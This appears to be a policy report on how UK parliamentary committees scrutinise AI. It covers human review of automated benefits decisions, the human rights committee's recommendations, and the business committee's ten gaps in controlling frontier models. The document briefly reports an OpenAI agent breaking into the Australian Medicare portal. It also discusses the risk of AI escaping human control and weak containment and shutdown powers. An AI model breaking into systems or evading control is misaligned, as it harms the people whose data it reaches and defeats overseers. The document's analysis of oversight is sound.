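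The cap of 40 is twice what the member asked for, but a court can still enforce it. The later review can determine whether 40 is low enough only if somebody measured how many errors the caseworkers caught before the cap. The first committee should therefore ask for that figure, even if it has no immediate use for it.

Three to five years after an Act becomes law, the responsible British department normally sends Parliament a memorandum on how it has worked, and a committee decides whether to look further. For the Automated Vehicles Act, the three-year point is May 2027, several months before the target date for full operation. A committee that reviewed the Act then would have few self-driving cars to examine. It would do better to count the three to five years from the date when the main duties start.

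### A 14-month inquiry into AI and human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has up to six members from each House of the UK Parliament. It launched an inquiry into AI in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten public evidence sessions. The committee lists academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister among its witnesses. It published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. The report contains 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

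The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) concludes that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee's evidence included AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. The committee lists the limits of human oversight among the failings of the present law, along with people not knowing that AI is in use and lacking a remedy. It wants Parliament to clarify and strengthen the data protection rules on automated decisions.

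Agencies also need to know what kind of human involvement would be enough, but the committee did not draft clauses. Parliament would still have to decide how much time, what information and what powers the reviewer should have.

The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that governments tend to try such systems first on people who have no power. She proposed starting with commercial litigants or wealthy tax avoiders instead: "Start with the people who have the power to complain about it." If they objected, the government would learn about faults early. But a system that works well on company accounts can still misread the payslips of someone with two jobs, so the agency would have to test it again before using it on claimants.

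### Who should carry the duties

The committee's main complaint is that existing law applies to whoever uses an AI system but largely not to whoever designs it. Large developers can use contracts to pass liability to customers who know less about the system and have fewer resources. The committee would require everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with stricter requirements for those with a larger role and for more serious risks.

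Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE compared this to the law on knives. Parliament bans the manufacture of some knives and the sale of others to certain groups, and separately punishes people who carry a knife without good reason or threaten someone with it. A rule at one stage does not excuse anyone at the next. The same approach suits automated benefits, where the provider and the agency control different things. A law that moved all responsibility to the provider would be as one-sided as the present arrangement, which leaves it with the agency.

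The committee recommends prior approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. British regulators currently lack the power to test AI systems before release or to keep unacceptable ones off the market. The committee also recommends banning some uses, such as subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the details.

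Rijo reports that the ban would also cover developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. This is the hardest of the proposals to turn into law because a regulator would need a test that identified such a system before its developer finished building it, and because much of the development takes place in the United States and China.

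The committee also wants a single independent AI regulator, created by statute, to take complaints, monitor harm, issue codes of practice and punish violations. Lefley had suggested a more modest body, based on a bill that Lord Holmes, a backbench peer, had introduced. This body would leave enforcement mainly to existing regulators and have a duty to keep looking for gaps between them. It would cost less and keep the regulators' specialist knowledge, but it would help a claimant only if somebody filled the gaps it found.

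Both designs need money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair told the committee that this was equivalent to a 35 per cent cut, according to Computer Weekly. On that estimate, it would need about £26 million to match its 2012 spending power, and more to hire staff to examine AI.

### The government's case for existing regulators

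The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defending the present arrangements on 25 February 2026. He argued that the law already applies to AI, so an employer that discriminates is liable whether it used AI or simpler statistics. He said the government finds it easier to regulate a particular harm than a technology with thousands of uses, and acts when it finds a gap. For example, some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, so ministers sought powers to bring them in. Most regulators check compliance after a product's release, but the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some advanced models before release.

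This approach has several advantages. A regulator that has spent years on medical devices will understand a hospital's AI tool better than a new AI regulator would, and a new Act can take years to pass. The approach also avoids having to define AI, since it covers simple software like Robodebt's as well.

The minister was less convincing on details. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it, his main example was the conditions for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act. Those conditions do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, and they do not require a regulator's approval in advance.

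Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP who attended as a guest, asked about an analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen a single analysis of that kind, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps. This seriously weakens an argument for relying on existing regulators, because the government cannot know that they leave no gaps if nobody has checked.

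### Waiting for an answer

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November 2026. On 1 December, leading figures from ten organisations complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that no reply had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed without any commitments. The government may still reply and accept some of the recommendations, but there is no penalty for breaking the two-month rule, so the committee can do little except complain and call the minister back.

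Governments answer some reports on AI. In May 2026 ministers replied to a Lords committee's report on AI and copyright, and confirmed that they no longer favoured letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out (Wired-Gov, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). They had announced the change in March, so the reply does not show that the committee caused it, but it gave the committee a written position to hold them to.

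A government can reply favourably to a committee and still not legislate. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, describes an earlier reply in which the government planned to give the AI Security Institute a statutory basis. In February 2026, Narayan told the human rights committee that he had seen no reason to think the institute needed a statutory basis for its access to models, though he would keep the matter under review. The King's Speech of July 2024 also promised legislation on the most powerful models, but more than two years later no AI bill has appeared.

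### Ten gaps in the control of frontier models

Four days after the missed deadline, another committee, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own report. It had opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The order was well chosen because the companies had to respond to particular allegations and could not simply describe their policies.

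The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's control of the most capable models. The right-hand column gives a practical consequence of each.

| Gap | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Officials and companies cannot agree when a model is too dangerous |
| No statutory power to gain access to models | The AI Security Institute tests what companies let it test |
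| No independent verification of safety claims | The government has to take a company's word |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | A model does damage before its release |
| No proof of safety before release | The public discovers the faults |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Victims learn of a breach months later, as Australia did |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Officials can see a danger and only ask the company to act |
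| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Poor liability and redress | Victims pay for the harm themselves |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees who know of a danger keep quiet |

Several of these powers work only in combination. A power to stop a model, such as California's proposed shutdown order, is of little use to officials who cannot detect danger in advance. Incident reports would help, but they depend on the company's honesty, which is one reason to protect employees who contradict the company.

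The committee accepts that the AI Security Institute has done valuable work through voluntary cooperation, but objects that cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action if the institute and a company disagree about safety. It thinks the government should decide which risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament for that decision. It proposes five approaches that would work together: laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. On the usual timetable, the government's reply is due by 18 January 2027.

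The human rights committee began with people subject to AI decisions, and the business committee began with the companies that build frontier models. A government could act on all ten gaps and still leave the benefits claimant without a proper review, because even a fairly simple model can wrongly refuse her claim. Fixing every benefits system would not by itself give the government a way to stop a dangerous new model.

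### What became of "Technology rules?"

In March 2022, the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules?*, a report on the use of AI in policing and criminal justice. The committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee, said that humans must make the final decisions and know how to question their tools, according to AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system* (2022). A later PoliticsHome article on the report, *AI can help fight crime*, said that this meant "more than the casual click". The committee wanted a compulsory register of algorithms and a duty on the police to be open about their AI tools, according to Biometric Update's *Hand-wringing about AI spreads to government and big business*.

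Witnesses described gaps in AI oversight to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025. Hooper said that public bodies did not properly use the government's mandatory standard for publishing details of its algorithms, and she wanted Parliament to put the standard into law. Lefley called police use of AI a "wild west". The 43 territorial forces in England and Wales could use AI in 43 different ways, had no central facility for testing it on police data, and often relied on sellers' claims about accuracy. Police had used one type of facial recognition for more than a year before the Home Office released evidence that, in Lefley's words, it was "100 times more inaccurate" for Black women than for white women.

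Almost four years after the Lords committee's report, someone arrested after a facial recognition match still had no right to know about the match. The report was still useful in one respect, because ministers who receive the same recommendation in 2026 cannot plausibly call the problem new. Baroness Hamwee, now a member of the human rights committee, can remind them of the earlier report.

### Ireland and the Inter-Parliamentary Union

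Ireland chose a more permanent arrangement in 2025, when its parliament created a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with members from both houses. Members who return to the subject every few weeks can learn enough to notice when a witness avoids a question, which is hard for a committee that also covers steel tariffs or prison conditions. But other committees may then leave AI to the specialists. The members who know most about benefits, for example, usually sit on the social protection committee, and they are most likely to ask what happens to a family whose payment stops.

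Irish ministers normally send the outline of a bill to a committee before they introduce it. At that stage a minister can accept a change without losing a vote. The Irish parliament can examine which national bodies enforce the EU's AI Act and whether they have enough staff, but it cannot rewrite the Act.

Committees can draw on the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments. The IPU's assembly adopted a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights in October 2024, and a conference in Malaysia produced the Kuala Lumpur Declaration on parliaments and responsible AI in November 2025. Neither text binds a government or creates a right enforceable in court. They are more useful to a member in a country with no AI law, who can ask ministers why they have not done what the country's own delegates supported. Parliaments could also use the IPU to share evidence, since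 a vendor may sell the same benefits software in several countries and describe its error rate differently in each.

### Questions that call for a number or a document

Narayan's hearing shows that the wording of a question affects how much a committee learns. The chair first asked whether he agreed that innovation should not undermine human rights. Hardly any minister would disagree, and he gave a long answer about trust. Chakrabarti's question about which regulators could block a system was much harder to answer in general terms, so the committee learned more from it.

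Questions like the following are difficult to answer with a statement of values.

| Who answers | Question | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Which regulator can stop this system before use, and under which section of which Act? | Whether the power exists |
| Minister | Will you send us the latest analysis of gaps in AI law, with its date? | Whether anyone has looked |
| Minister | How many people at each regulator can test an AI system, and what is their budget? | Whether the regulator can use its powers |
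| Minister | How many decisions did the department reverse last year, and how many similar cases did it then reopen? | Whether appeals correct the system |
| Deployer | What is the median time your reviewers spend on a refusal, according to the logs? | Whether they can read the file |
| Deployer | What share of planted errors did they catch, and what share of correct outputs did they reject? | Whether review does more good than harm |
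| Deployer | Will you send us the targets and scorecards you use for reviewers? | Whether staff pay a price for disagreeing |
| Deployer | On how many days last year could you have run the service without the system? | Whether anyone could afford to switch it off |
| Vendor | What was the error rate for each main group of users, and who ran the test? | Whether the average hides a badly served group |
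| Vendor | How many minutes of human review per case do your instructions assume? | Whether the customer has budgeted for it |
| Vendor | Which clause of the contract says who pays for a wrong decision? | Whether the vendor has passed on the risk |
| Vendor | For each serious incident last year, how many days passed before you found it and before you told those affected? | Whether the delay lay in detection or disclosure |

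A committee should send these questions at least two weeks before the hearing, so that witnesses have time to prepare answers. It can then check the numbers against one another. Suppose an agency says that two reviewers fully examine 30,000 refusals a year. If each reviewer works 220 days, each must examine about 68 refusals a day, which leaves about seven minutes per refusal in an eight-hour day with no breaks. Members can use this calculation to ask the agency what it means by "fully".

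If the agency does not hold a figure, the committee should say so in its report. When a witness promises to write later, the committee should set a deadline and publish the letter. Narayan offered to write on several points, including what powers the Government Digital Service has to enforce AI standards across departments.

Vendors often refuse to disclose information about their systems, citing commercial secrecy. Hooper warned the committee not to be "hoodwinked" by this argument. She wanted to know what data go into a system, what the company does with them, and whether it has tested the results for breaches of human rights, but she did not ask for trade secrets. A committee can read sensitive test results in private and still publish the overall error rate.

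### Party control, time and expertise

Governing parties have less control over inquiries than over bills. In November 2026, Labour was in government and held seven of the eleven seats on the business committee, yet the committee published a list of ten failings in the government's framework. Loyal members risk little by backing a critical inquiry report, because ministers can ignore it. An amendment to a bill would bind ministers, so party managers watch votes on bills much more closely.

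Committees are also short of time. In one afternoon session, the human rights committee asked Narayan about regulation, an international treaty, chatbots, British technology companies, procurement and compensation. In December the chair and other members repeatedly cut witnesses short, once while Lefley was explaining why people cannot challenge police facial recognition. To find out whether human review works, a committee could spend a whole session on one agency and question a caseworker, her manager and an appeals officer.

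Few members can judge an accuracy test by themselves, so committees get help from experts. The human rights committee appointed Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, as its special adviser. The House of Commons Library, which provides members with impartial research, published Rough's briefing *AI safety* (2026) the day before the business committee's first hearing. A committee examining benefits software also needs a statistician who can say whether 50 test cases are enough.

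Committees find it hard to be both quick and thorough. The human rights committee took its last oral evidence almost four months before an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, and published its report three months after the breach. The business committee reported only 36 days after its opening hearing, so it could take account of such incidents but had little time to test the companies' answers. It has kept its inquiry open and plans further reports, which is probably the best compromise for such a fast-changing subject.

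Members who get no answer from ministers can still use what they have learned to ask for a debate, recall the minister, or propose amendments to a forthcoming bill. When Hooper told the human rights committee that AI-generated election material needed clear labels, Alex Sobel, who later became its chair, pointed out that an elections bill was due in the new year and suggested amending it.
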